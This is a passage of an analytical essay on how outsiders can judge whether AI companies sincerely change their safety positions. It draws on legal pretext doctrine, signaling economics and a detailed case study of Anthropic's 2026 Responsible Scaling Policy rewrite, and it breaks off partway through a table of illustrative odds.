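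Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive. Lin stressed that showing it *could* have done the same wasn't enough. We can likewise ask whether an AI company would have changed its position without the interest, but here the government had to prove its answer. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin answered that Anthropic had imposed the same two restrictions for years, while the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. She acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

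Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Four weeks later, the government won the other case when a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support", since Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

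The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly. She wrote that it doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The disagreement comes partly from the laws themselves. The statute in the Washington case didn't require the Pentagon to believe Anthropic was a saboteur, so evidence that it had never believed this mattered less. The appeals court was also reluctant to second-guess the military. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

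But the panel also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, so an outsider shouldn't treat Lin's view of the Pentagon's motives as settled. The panel found that the Pentagon had good grounds for its fear, but that doesn't show that Hegseth acted on it, just as Ross's adequate grounds for his census question didn't show why he wanted it.

The courts also disagreed about the skipped procedures. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the panel as finding that a chance to respond first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The panel therefore treated the skipped procedures as harmless, whereas Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had heard more. The panel's finding leaves Hegseth's motive unclear. If no new facts would have changed his decision, he may already have had overwhelming evidence,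 or he may not have been deciding on the evidence.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

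### Criticism of the framework

Some judges want to abandon the three steps. Justice Clarence Thomas criticized them in two 2025 opinions, both joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, though neither changed the law. In March the Supreme Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, the case of a fire chief who said his city had fired him for attending a religious leadership event. Thomas dissented, arguing that few of the Court's precedents had caused as much confusion. In June the Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that white, straight and other majority-group employees don't have to meet a higher standard than anyone else. Thomas agreed but added that the three steps have no basis in the text of Title VII.

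Thomas's main complaint is about cases that end before trial. At that stage, a judge is supposed to ask only whether a reasonable jury could find for the employee. Thomas thinks the framework leads judges to demand too much, because they treat a failure to prove pretext as the end of the case. Judge Kevin Newsom had argued in *Tynes v. Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023) that courts should drop the framework's steps and look at all the evidence together.

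Pretext can also be the wrong thing to look for. Since 1991, an employee has been able to win under Title VII by showing that race was one of several motives. Daniel's manager might have cared about both the expenses and Daniel's race. The stated reason would then be true, and a court that looked only for a false one would miss the discrimination. An outsider could make the same mistake about an AI company that cited sound safety research, and sincerely believed it, when it dropped a rule, but would have kept the rule if doing so had not hurt its interests.

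The framework does help employees who lack direct evidence, because it makes the employer explain itself. Outsiders who study AI companies can borrow that requirement without the rest of the framework. If a reporter gets a company to name the particular finding that changed its mind, the reporter can check it, whereas "we learned a lot" is too vague to be false. Once the company has explained itself, forcing the evidence into steps adds nothing, and Newsom's approach is closer to multiplying likelihood ratios.

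### What carries over to AI companies

The same list of evidence applies to AI companies, because it depends on how people behave when they hide a motive, not on which law they are accused of breaking. OpenAI gave reporters one explanation for deleting its ban on military uses and a fuller, different one days later. A court would ask whether the explanation had changed or only become more detailed.

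Departures from procedure may be the most neglected item on the list. If OpenAI's leaders ever weakened a safeguard without asking the company's Safety Advisory Group, that would be suspicious even if their stated reason was excellent. An urgent problem might excuse acting before asking the group, so it would matter whether they consulted it afterwards.

Outsiders can't force a company to hand over documents. Anthropic could read Michael's memo, and Musk's lawyers could read Brockman's notes, because they had sued and the other side had to produce them. If nobody finds a damning record about an AI company, that may only mean that nobody could look, whereas an employee whose lawyer has searched the manager's email and found nothing has learned much more.

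An AI company that reverses its position also has no burden of proof. In court, if Daniel makes his initial showing and the company he is suing refuses to give a reason, he should win. An AI company can refuse to explain a reversal and lose only some goodwill. Civil courts also decide for whichever side is more likely to be right, however narrowly, which makes sense if wrongly ruling for either side is about equally bad. Mistakes have different consequences for a journalist and a regulator, so neither should adopt the courts' threshold without thinking about it.

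Finally, courts look for a motive that the law forbids. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate by race, for example, and the Constitution forbids the government to punish its critics for their criticism. No general law forbids an AI company to weaken a voluntary policy because it wants more revenue, so proving that motive may not establish anything illegal. The closest prohibition may be in California's SB-53, which bars AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, or about how they manage those risks. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover an executive's statement of a reasonable conclusion that he sincerely believed, even if he had persuaded himself of it because it was convenient.

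## How companies can pass the tests without being sincere

A company that knows these tests can supply what outsiders look for. In the earlier example, an outsider checked whether the invented company's memo discussed the two studies that supported its safety test. Finding them there would have lowered the probability she gave to interest as the motive from 50% to 32%. Suppose she publishes her method and companies adapt. Those driven by interest now discuss inconvenient studies 80% of the time, up from 40%, and honest ones do so 95% of the time, up from 85%. Finding the studies in the next memo would then lower her probability only from 50% to 46%.

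Leaving them out would be as damaging as before, because the likelihood ratio is still 4 (20 divided by 5). But fewer insincere companies would make that mistake. Publishing a test mainly reduces what outsiders can learn when a company passes it.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him and distinguishes several ways this can happen. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four of them, and two matter here. People can deliberately game a measure, and a measure can accompany a goal without causing it, so that changing the measure does nothing for the goal. For example, honest companies may tend to publish detailed changelogs, but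 making every company publish one wouldn't make them honest.

Rewarding a measure can also do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If a few companies can look far more sincere than they are, an outsider who trusts whichever company looks most sincere may well pick one of them.

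### When a sacrifice separates sincere companies from insincere ones

Some signs keep their value even when everyone knows about them. Spence (1973) explained why in *Job Market Signaling*, using the example of an employer who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. Able workers are worth 2 to the employer and less able workers 1. Reaching education level y takes money and effort worth y for a less able person and y/2 for an able one. If the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else, reaching y* raises a person's pay by 1. Able people do so if y*/2 is less than 1, and the others don't if y* is more than 1. So any required level between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, even though education makes nobody more productive in the example.

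The same condition applies to a company that makes a sacrifice to show that it is sincere:

cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model costs any company $200 million a month in sales. A sincere company values the safety work it can do during the delay at $125 million a month, so its net cost is $75 million a month. Being believed is at first worth $300 million in goodwill, recruitment and lighter regulation, but this rises to $500 million when the company prepares to sell shares.

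| Delay | Benefit of being believed | Net cost if sincere | Net cost if insincere | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $300 million | $150 million | $400 million | Only sincere companies |
| 2 months | $500 million | $150 million | $400 million | Both |
| 4 months | $500 million | $300 million | $800 million | Only sincere companies |

In the second row, outsiders can no longer learn anything from the delay. They can fix this by expecting four months, but then a sincere company has to delay twice as long to prove the same thing. Spence found that signaling can be wasteful in this way. If the two groups in his model are equal in size, everyone would be better off if nobody signaled.

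The condition also fails if the sacrifice is equally hard for sincere and insincere companies, since both will then make the same choice. Companies also differ in wealth, so a rich insincere company may find a delay easier to bear than a poor sincere one. Critics of the sacrifices made in 2026 were in effect arguing that any company, sincere or not, would have gained more than it lost.

### What words alone can show

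A company loses almost nothing by saying most of what it tells outsiders. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and its messages can be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

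Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants safeguards exactly as strong as the danger. The company wants them 10 points weaker. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would understate them, so the regulator can't believe them. But it can believe a company that says only "low", meaning below 70, or "high". The regulator then sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. A company whose model's danger is 70 wants safeguards of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so companies on either side of 70 do best by telling the truth. If the company wanted safeguards more than 25 points weaker, it would say "low" whatever the danger, and the regulator would learn nothing.

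What a company says is most useful on questions where its interests match the public's. For example, a warning from its engineers about a flaw that would also crash the company's own servers deserves more trust than its reasons for dropping an expensive test.

### Plans that companies announced and didn't carry out

Symbolic compliance means adopting a policy for show without putting it into practice. The best evidence that it benefits companies comes from corporate finance. In the 1980s, investors were pressing American companies to tie executives' pay to long-term performance. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied 408 companies and found 197 cases of a company adopting such a plan for its chief executive. In 102 of those cases, the company never announced any awards under the plan.

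Investors rewarded the unused plans anyway. Over two days, the shares of companies that didn't use their plans gained 2.13% more than expected, compared with 1.85% for companies that did, and the gains hadn't faded a year later. Companies with unused plans gained 2.83% if they said the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders', and 1.37% if they didn't. Companies with unused plans were also less likely to strengthen their boards afterwards, for example by splitting the jobs of chief executive and chair, so the unused plans may have helped executives avoid a real reform.

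Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found the same behavior in stock buybacks, where a company announces that it will repurchase some of its own shares. On average, companies left 57% of the shares in their earlier programs unbought. They carried out less of a program if the chief executive had more power over the board, or if they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own buybacks. Companies that had left a pay plan unused were also more likely to neglect a buyback, perhaps because they had learned they could get away with it.

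An unfinished buyback isn't proof of bad faith. A price war or a lawsuit can use up the money, as Westphal and Zajac acknowledge, although such accidents wouldn't explain why companies with powerful chief executives bought less. CFA Institute (2016) describes evidence for another innocent explanation, that an announcement alerts speculators to a cheap share and they push its price up, leaving the company with less reason to buy. A study of more than 7,600 buybacks, reported by the Illinois News Bureau, found that financially distressed companies were less likely to follow through. They may have been insincere, since they had the most to gain from an empty promise, but they also had the least money to carry out a buyback they intended to complete.

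Adopting a practice can become weaker evidence of sincerity as the practice spreads. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), early adopters of the pay plans were more likely to be sincere about them, while later adopters may have wanted mainly to look legitimate. Staw and Epstein (2000) describe similar research on other innovations, in which practical need became a weaker predictor of adoption over time. If safety frameworks follow this pattern, the first company to publish one gave better evidence of its sincerity than a company that did so after investors and governments had come to expect it.

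### How to fake each test

The table lists the tests from hardest to easiest to fake. "Possible" means the method could work, but none of the cases discussed so far confirms that a company used it.

| Test | Counterfeit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Updating against interest | A small, showy sacrifice | Documented outside AI, in the unused pay plans |
| Private records | Memos written to leak | Possible |
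| Timing | Backdated statements, or doubts planted early for later use | Possible |
| Consistent principles | A broad principle with built-in exceptions | Possible |
| The courts' checks for pretext | A proper request or review, arranged after the decision | Documented in government, in the census case |
| Conditions published in advance | A condition that is almost sure to be met | Possible, though escape clauses are common |
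| Predictions | A safe or vague prediction | Vague predictions documented, intent unproven |
| Open announcement | A long changelog that buries the weakening | Long accounts with gaps documented, intent unproven |
| Same message to every audience | One script for everybody | Possible |

Nobody has measured how hard these tests are to fake, so their order is a judgment based on how much an insincere company would lose by passing each one and how much of the evidence the company controls.

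Giving every audience the same message ranks last in the table because it takes one meeting and is as easy for an insincere company as for a sincere one. A changelog takes more work, but the company writes all of it and can list sixty edits while describing the one that matters as a clarification. Predictions and conditions are slightly harder to fake because the company doesn't control what happens next. But it chooses what to predict, and "our rivals will release stronger models this year" carries little risk. A demanding prediction with a deadline would rank much higher.

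Faking a proper procedure is hard because other people have to cooperate, and some of them may keep emails that show it was staged. Faking commitment to a principle is even harder if outsiders hold the company to it in every relevant decision. But the company can get around this by choosing a principle such as "we hold back a model when its risks outweigh its benefits". Since the company does the weighing, it can claim that any decision it makes follows the principle.

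A company can pass a test of timing without backdating anything, by recording doubts about all its rules in advance. If it has fifty safety rules and someone writes a separate memo doubting each one, it will have an early record of doubt about whichever rule it later wants to drop. An outsider who finds such a memo should ask how many similar memos the company has about rules it kept.

A company can easily write a single all-staff memo with reporters in mind. Faking the thousands of private messages that a lawsuit can uncover would be much harder, since many people would have to keep up the act for years. A large sacrifice is the hardest sign to fake because the company bears the loss whether or not it is sincere, while a small sacrifice is among the easiest.

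### What outsiders can do about it

Outside verification makes an empty promise easier to detect. According to Baker, Veit and Powell's *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, American law already forbade companies to announce a larger share buyback than they expected to make. But a company's expectations are hard to prove. From January 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report each quarter what they had bought. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open* (2007) tracked the 365 buyback programs announced in 2004 and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. Other conditions could also have changed, but the result suggests that checking what companies do can work even when a ban on insincere announcements doesn't.

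Economists have separate models for verifiable claims, in which the sender "can withhold information but not lie" (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). Silence is more revealing then, because a company with good results would want to show them. Expert observers may also reduce the need for signals. In the hiring model of *Signaling to Experts*, workers signal less as employers get better at judging ability for themselves. Similarly, if evaluators inside an AI company could see whether it still ran its safety tests, outsiders would depend less on its sacrifices and announcements. The evaluators would have to be free to publish their findings, and they could confirm what the company did more easily than why it did it.

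Outsiders can also choose what to check after the company has acted. Suppose a company has made twenty safety decisions and tidied the records of fifteen. An auditor who picks three decisions at random has a 40% chance of seeing only tidied records. If she picks six, the chance falls to 13%. The selection should be random because a critic who chooses the decisions herself can find whatever she wants. It also helps to publish the method beforehand and draw the sample afterwards.

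Records made before anyone knew they would matter are valuable for a related reason. Spence calls things a person can alter, such as education, "signals", and things they can't alter, such as age, "indices". An old email is closer to an index, as long as someone other than the company can supply the full text. OpenAI couldn't change what Sutskever wrote about openness in 2016, but it could choose how much of his email to quote.

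The last countermeasure is to watch the company for a long time. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas an AI company faces the same investors, lawmakers and critics year after year. An insincere company has to keep acting as a sincere one would, and if it does so fully for long enough, the public gets most of what a sincere company would have given it. But watching only helps if somebody tracks whether the company does what it said it would. Westphal and Zajac found no sign that investors grew more skeptical of buyback announcements as evidence of unfinished programs accumulated. A good record is also least reassuring when the stakes suddenly rise, because a company could behave well for ten years and then give up its reputation for one very profitable decision.

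### The critic who can't be wrong

Knowing how companies could fake the tests can also make a critic too suspicious. She can say that a company is guilty if it hides its reasons and managing its image if it publishes them, or that it wants money if it accepts a profitable contract and publicity if it refuses. Her charge is then unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing the company could do would count against it, so it can't help anyone distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one.

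Blanket suspicion can also destroy signals that work. In the delayed-model example, a sincere company gave up $150 million because being believed was worth $300 million. If critics dismiss every sacrifice, and being believed becomes worth only $100 million, sincere companies that need the benefit to justify the delay won't delay either. The critics will then think the lack of sacrifices confirms their suspicion.

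A critic who suspects that a company is acting strategically should say what else she would expect it to do. If she thinks it delayed a model for publicity, she can predict that it won't make similar sacrifices out of public view, and an auditor may be able to check. She should also say in advance what would lower her suspicion, and by how much.

A critic may be right that a particular good sign is weak evidence, but weak evidence adds up. In the example at the start of this section, discussing the inconvenient studies lowered the probability that the company was rationalizing its interest only from 50% to 46%. If a company did ten equally reassuring things, and they were independent, the probability would fall to 15%. A critic who dismissed each one as too small to matter would still be at 50%. She would be right to stay near 50% if the same communications office had planned all ten.

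## All the tests applied to one reversal: Anthropic's 2026 safety policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic said it had learned that the old policy had shortcomings, while its critics said the company had broken its word when keeping it became expensive. Enough is public about this reversal for an outsider to apply every test.

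### What Anthropic promised before and after

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delays only in situations that depend on competitors |
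| Careless rivals | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic promises less from the start |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had put in place in May 2025 but gave up a promise about the next level, ASL-4. It had never fully defined ASL-4, which was supposed to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights.

Anthropic also retained a promise to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as long as safety requires, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches those measures. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The promise doesn't apply if even one competitor with weak safety measures matches Anthropic's capabilities.

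### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic said three things together had made the old policy unworkable. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, a single company might find the highest safeguards impossible to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

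Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on rivals. He told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz quotes both remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months, but it worried that competitors would go ahead without strong safeguards while it paused.

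Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives one reason that is less flattering to the company. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities, although he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. He also says he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and that he mainly wanted to fix a badly designed policy.

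### The case for the change

Karnofsky argues that nobody should have expected these policies to make one company pause on its own. When he helped METR develop the idea in 2023, he hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give governments something to copy and spread agreement about the risks. He thinks they did speed up safeguards when the goal was within reach. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons because many departments knew that the policy required it. But ASL-4 looked so far out of reach that preparing for it produced little except desperate projects and a hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

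Karnofsky also doubts that Anthropic would alarm anyone by pausing alone. The company expects to spend a long time unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. He thinks that if it paused during that time, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing alone might be right one day, but doesn't believe anyone can say in advance when. He also thought that waiting to change the old rule until it was about to apply would have set a worse example than changing it early.

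Amodei defended the reversal in his October reply to Calvin by saying the company needed flexibility. This fits his wider argument that Anthropic does more to raise the industry's standards while it is at the frontier. An open-ended pause would cause it to lose that position.

### The case against it

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep its promise. But he says it still broke the promise, and that people had relied on it when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. He thinks that if Anthropic meant its commitment to depend on what others did, it should have said so prominently. Karnofsky complains that the public treated the policy as sacred, but Mowshowitz answers that the public's anger was the only thing enforcing it.

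He expects the new policy to do harm as well. If "you should see the other guy" is a good enough excuse, a company can use it to justify almost any risk. A company that endorses the logic of a race also makes its rivals less willing to hold back. He also complains that Anthropic blames a lack of political will when its leaders did little to build that will.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, says he never believed the policy. As far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later always "renege as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he names is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with a promised ethics board. He would say that an outsider who hasn't yet looked at any evidence about this case should give a company's promise of a future sacrifice almost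 no credit.

### A third reading

Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to favor it on balance. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, as it did. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

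They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. Finally, they worry that the new documents rely mostly on the company's own account of itself.

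None of this shows what caused the reversal. Since competition was both Anthropic's incentive and one of its reasons, it helps to imagine a lab with the same mission and rivals but no shareholders and no staff who owned stock.

### Timing

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and says he began pushing for the change a month later. Drake Thomas, another employee, says early discussion of a similar policy was widely available to staff that January. So the idea was about a year old when Anthropic adopted it.

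This makes the Pentagon dispute an unlikely cause. Hegseth threatened the supply-chain designation on the day version 3.0 took effect, and the dispute had reached the news only the month before. It also concerned the military's use of Claude, which this policy doesn't govern. The dispute could have affected the release date, but not an idea that was already a year old. Fundraising is harder to exclude because it has no single date. Amodei's message about Gulf investors came five months after Karnofsky began pushing, but Anthropic had needed capital before that too, and it had faced competition from the start.

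Some of the evidence came before Karnofsky made up his mind, and some came after. Anthropic already listed RAND's 2024 report as guidance in version 2.2, but much of the uncertainty about biological risk emerged after May 2025. This timing matters less for judging the company than for judging Karnofsky, since the board approved the change later and could have relied on the newer evidence. The expensive requirement was also getting closer, because Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. A skeptic will say that the company rethought its promise when keeping it was about to become expensive, but people often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they start preparing to follow it.

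A change in staff may explain part of the reversal. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is a fierce critic of the policy, agrees that Karnofsky had always described these commitments as looser than his colleagues did. Anthropic put the policy in the hands of Karnofsky, who had never wanted it to force the company to pause alone. But he had helped invent such policies, so a company that meant to keep its promise might also have hired him.

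### Different audiences and the company's interest

Anthropic's leaders described the size of the change differently. Kaplan told *TIME*, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." Karnofsky, as quoted by Williams and Freund, called the move away from implied promises to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". Kaplan may have meant that the company's aims were the same, so the two statements differ in emphasis more than they contradict each other. Anthropic later told investors in its S-1 much the same thing it had told the public, that it wouldn't slow down alone.

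The change clearly served Anthropic's interest, since it removed the risk of a pause that could have lasted years. Anthropic did take on new obligations. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which must also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, and in some cases it has to let outsiders review the report. It also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and report whether it met them. These obligations take staff time and perhaps bring some embarrassment, but they are a far smaller burden than a long pause. Anthropic's later six-week delay and the sacrifices Amodei listed for Calvin are evidence about other decisions, and don't make this one a sacrifice.

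### What has happened to its predictions

Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pause of its Astra work in August, which its own framework supported, is nearly a counterexample. But the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been part of the reason for the pause, and Karnofsky didn't define "significantly".

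Kaplan's claim that stopping wouldn't help anyone has held up less well, since Amodei called for a slower pace in September and Anthropic itself delayed in November. If a lone delay is useless, Anthropic had no good reason to delay. Its defenders can reply that six weeks fits within its lead over rivals, whereas ASL-4 might have required a delay of years. The summer's incidents had also given people a reason to take an alarm seriously. The delay is therefore compatible with Karnofsky's view that a company may sometimes choose to pause but shouldn't promise to.

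The delay also casts doubt on the skeptics' prediction that Anthropic would never make such a sacrifice. Mowshowitz promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself. He didn't say how long the pause or how large the sacrifice had to be, so people can argue about whether six weeks is enough. Some of Anthropic's supporters, by contrast, had expected the old policy to force a pause eventually. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April the market's probability was about zero.

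Karnofsky's claim that the old rule discouraged staff from declaring dangerous capabilities is also still unresolved. If it is true, staff should declare them more readily now that less depends on doing so. Outsiders could check this by comparing how Anthropic treated borderline results before and after February 2026.

### Whether Anthropic accepts its own principle

Anthropic's reasoning implies that a safety measure achieves little if one company adopts it while its rivals carry on. Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI made a deal instead. By that reasoning, the refusal changed little, and Anthropic could have saved a great deal of business by citing the principle and accepting the terms. It later held back Mythos as well. So Anthropic didn't use the principle every time it would have been profitable.

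These cases differ from the old promise in two important ways. A company can refuse to take part in mass surveillance because it is wrong, even if another company will help instead. Holding back Mythos for four months was also a much smaller sacrifice than a pause of several years would have been. A company driven by self-interest could keep some principles and drop only the one that required the largest sacrifice.

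Under this principle, Anthropic should also campaign hard for laws that bind everyone. In March, Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own reasoning required. Amodei's autumn essays went further, but critics found the bill Anthropic drafted for Congress too weak. The result of this test depends mostly on whether one looks at what Anthropic gave up or what it asked lawmakers to do.

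### The announcement and the escape clause

Anthropic announced the most important change and gave competition as a reason, so pretext is unlikely, even though Zhu counted 27 other changes that the company didn't announce.

Anthropic's earlier policies contained an exception that broadened over time. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version in 2023, when Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, it was enough that a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

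Anthropic kept this wider exception in a footnote to version 2.2. It applied only if the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world and Anthropic's own contribution to that risk was small. The company would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. But Anthropic named no independent judge, set no deadline, and said only that it "might" lower its safeguards.

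Anyone who read the footnote knew that the promise had an exception, but Anthropic didn't use it. Instead, it rewrote the promise before the emergency that the exception was meant for. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first, whereas the old exception applied only if another developer was passing it or about to.

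Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it, partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans and partly because he thought using the exception would alarm nobody. Anthropic had also reserved the right to amend the policy, and Karnofsky points out that the rewrite took a year of work. Later edits seem to have been easier, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

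### What staff had told people

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. In the one surviving public example, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, responded to a complaint that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He called the complaint an "exceedingly lazy" take and quoted the sentence beginning "we commit to pause". He now says he was defending only the clarity of the conditions and never claimed they couldn't change.

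Thomas disputes that this comment is a good example but accepts much of the wider complaint. He writes that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does, and that this "merits criticism". His admission is credible because it counts against his employer and himself. He also says there was no secret version that spelled out how binding the commitments were.

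These accounts are better evidence about the original promise than about why Anthropic dropped it. The stronger reading helped the company recruit people and answer critics while it required no sacrifice, and the company rejected that reading when it was about to require one. We would expect this if the company was acting in its own interest. But staff who sincerely believed in the promise in 2023 could also have learned better by 2026, as Thomas says he did. No public internal documents show what the leaders said to each other.

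### Procedure

A court looking for pretext would find little evidence of it here. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the rewrite, though only "very recently". A late vote could mean that the board had no real choice, but boards often vote at the end of a long process. Anthropic and Karnofsky also both gave their reasons at the time of the release, so the differences between their accounts look more like added detail than shifting explanations.

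### What people with little to gain concluded

The opinions of people who wouldn't profit from the change are the closest substitute for a comparison with a laboratory that has no shareholders. Williams and Freund preferred the change to the alternatives. Even Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that abandoning it was right, given what Anthropic is trying to do. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it once promised to.

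This is good evidence that an unbiased person could have reached Anthropic's conclusion, but weaker evidence that Anthropic reached it without bias. Habryka also thinks the company should never have published the original policy. If that policy's flaws were already obvious in 2023, the delay in noticing them was convenient for Anthropic.

### The results together

| Test | Result | Strength | Best counter-reading |
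|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The idea is a year older than the Pentagon dispute, but competition is older still | Weak, for updating | The costly threshold was getting closer |
| Different audiences | Mostly consistent, with "no U-turn" against "biggest change" | Very weak | Kaplan was talking about the company's aims |
| Against interest | The change saved Anthropic from a possible long pause | Weak, for interest | Its first rules may have been badly designed |
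| Predictions | Kaplan's claim did badly, Karnofsky's is in doubt | Weak, mixed | Circumstances changed over the summer |
| Consistent principle | Anthropic refused the Pentagon alone | Weak, for updating | Refusing cost less than pausing for years |
| Open announcement | It announced the main change | Weak, for updating | Motivated reasoners announce changes too |
| Published conditions | It rewrote the promise without claiming the exception applied | Moderate, for interest | Rewriting early was more honest than waiting |
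| Private records | Staff had called the policy binding | Weak, for interest | They sincerely changed their minds |
| Courts' checks | No known departure from procedure | Almost none | The board may have had no real choice |
| People with little to gain | Several endorsed the change | Moderate, for updating | A company can rationalize its way to a sound policy |

A skeptical reader and a sympathetic reader can accept all these results and still disagree about what they imply. In the next table, a ratio above 1 favors the explanation that Anthropic rationalized its interest over the explanation that it changed its mind. The numbers are illustrative, and each ratio already accounts for overlap with the rows above it, so the readers can multiply them.

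| Evidence | Skeptical reader | Sympathetic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds on interest | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
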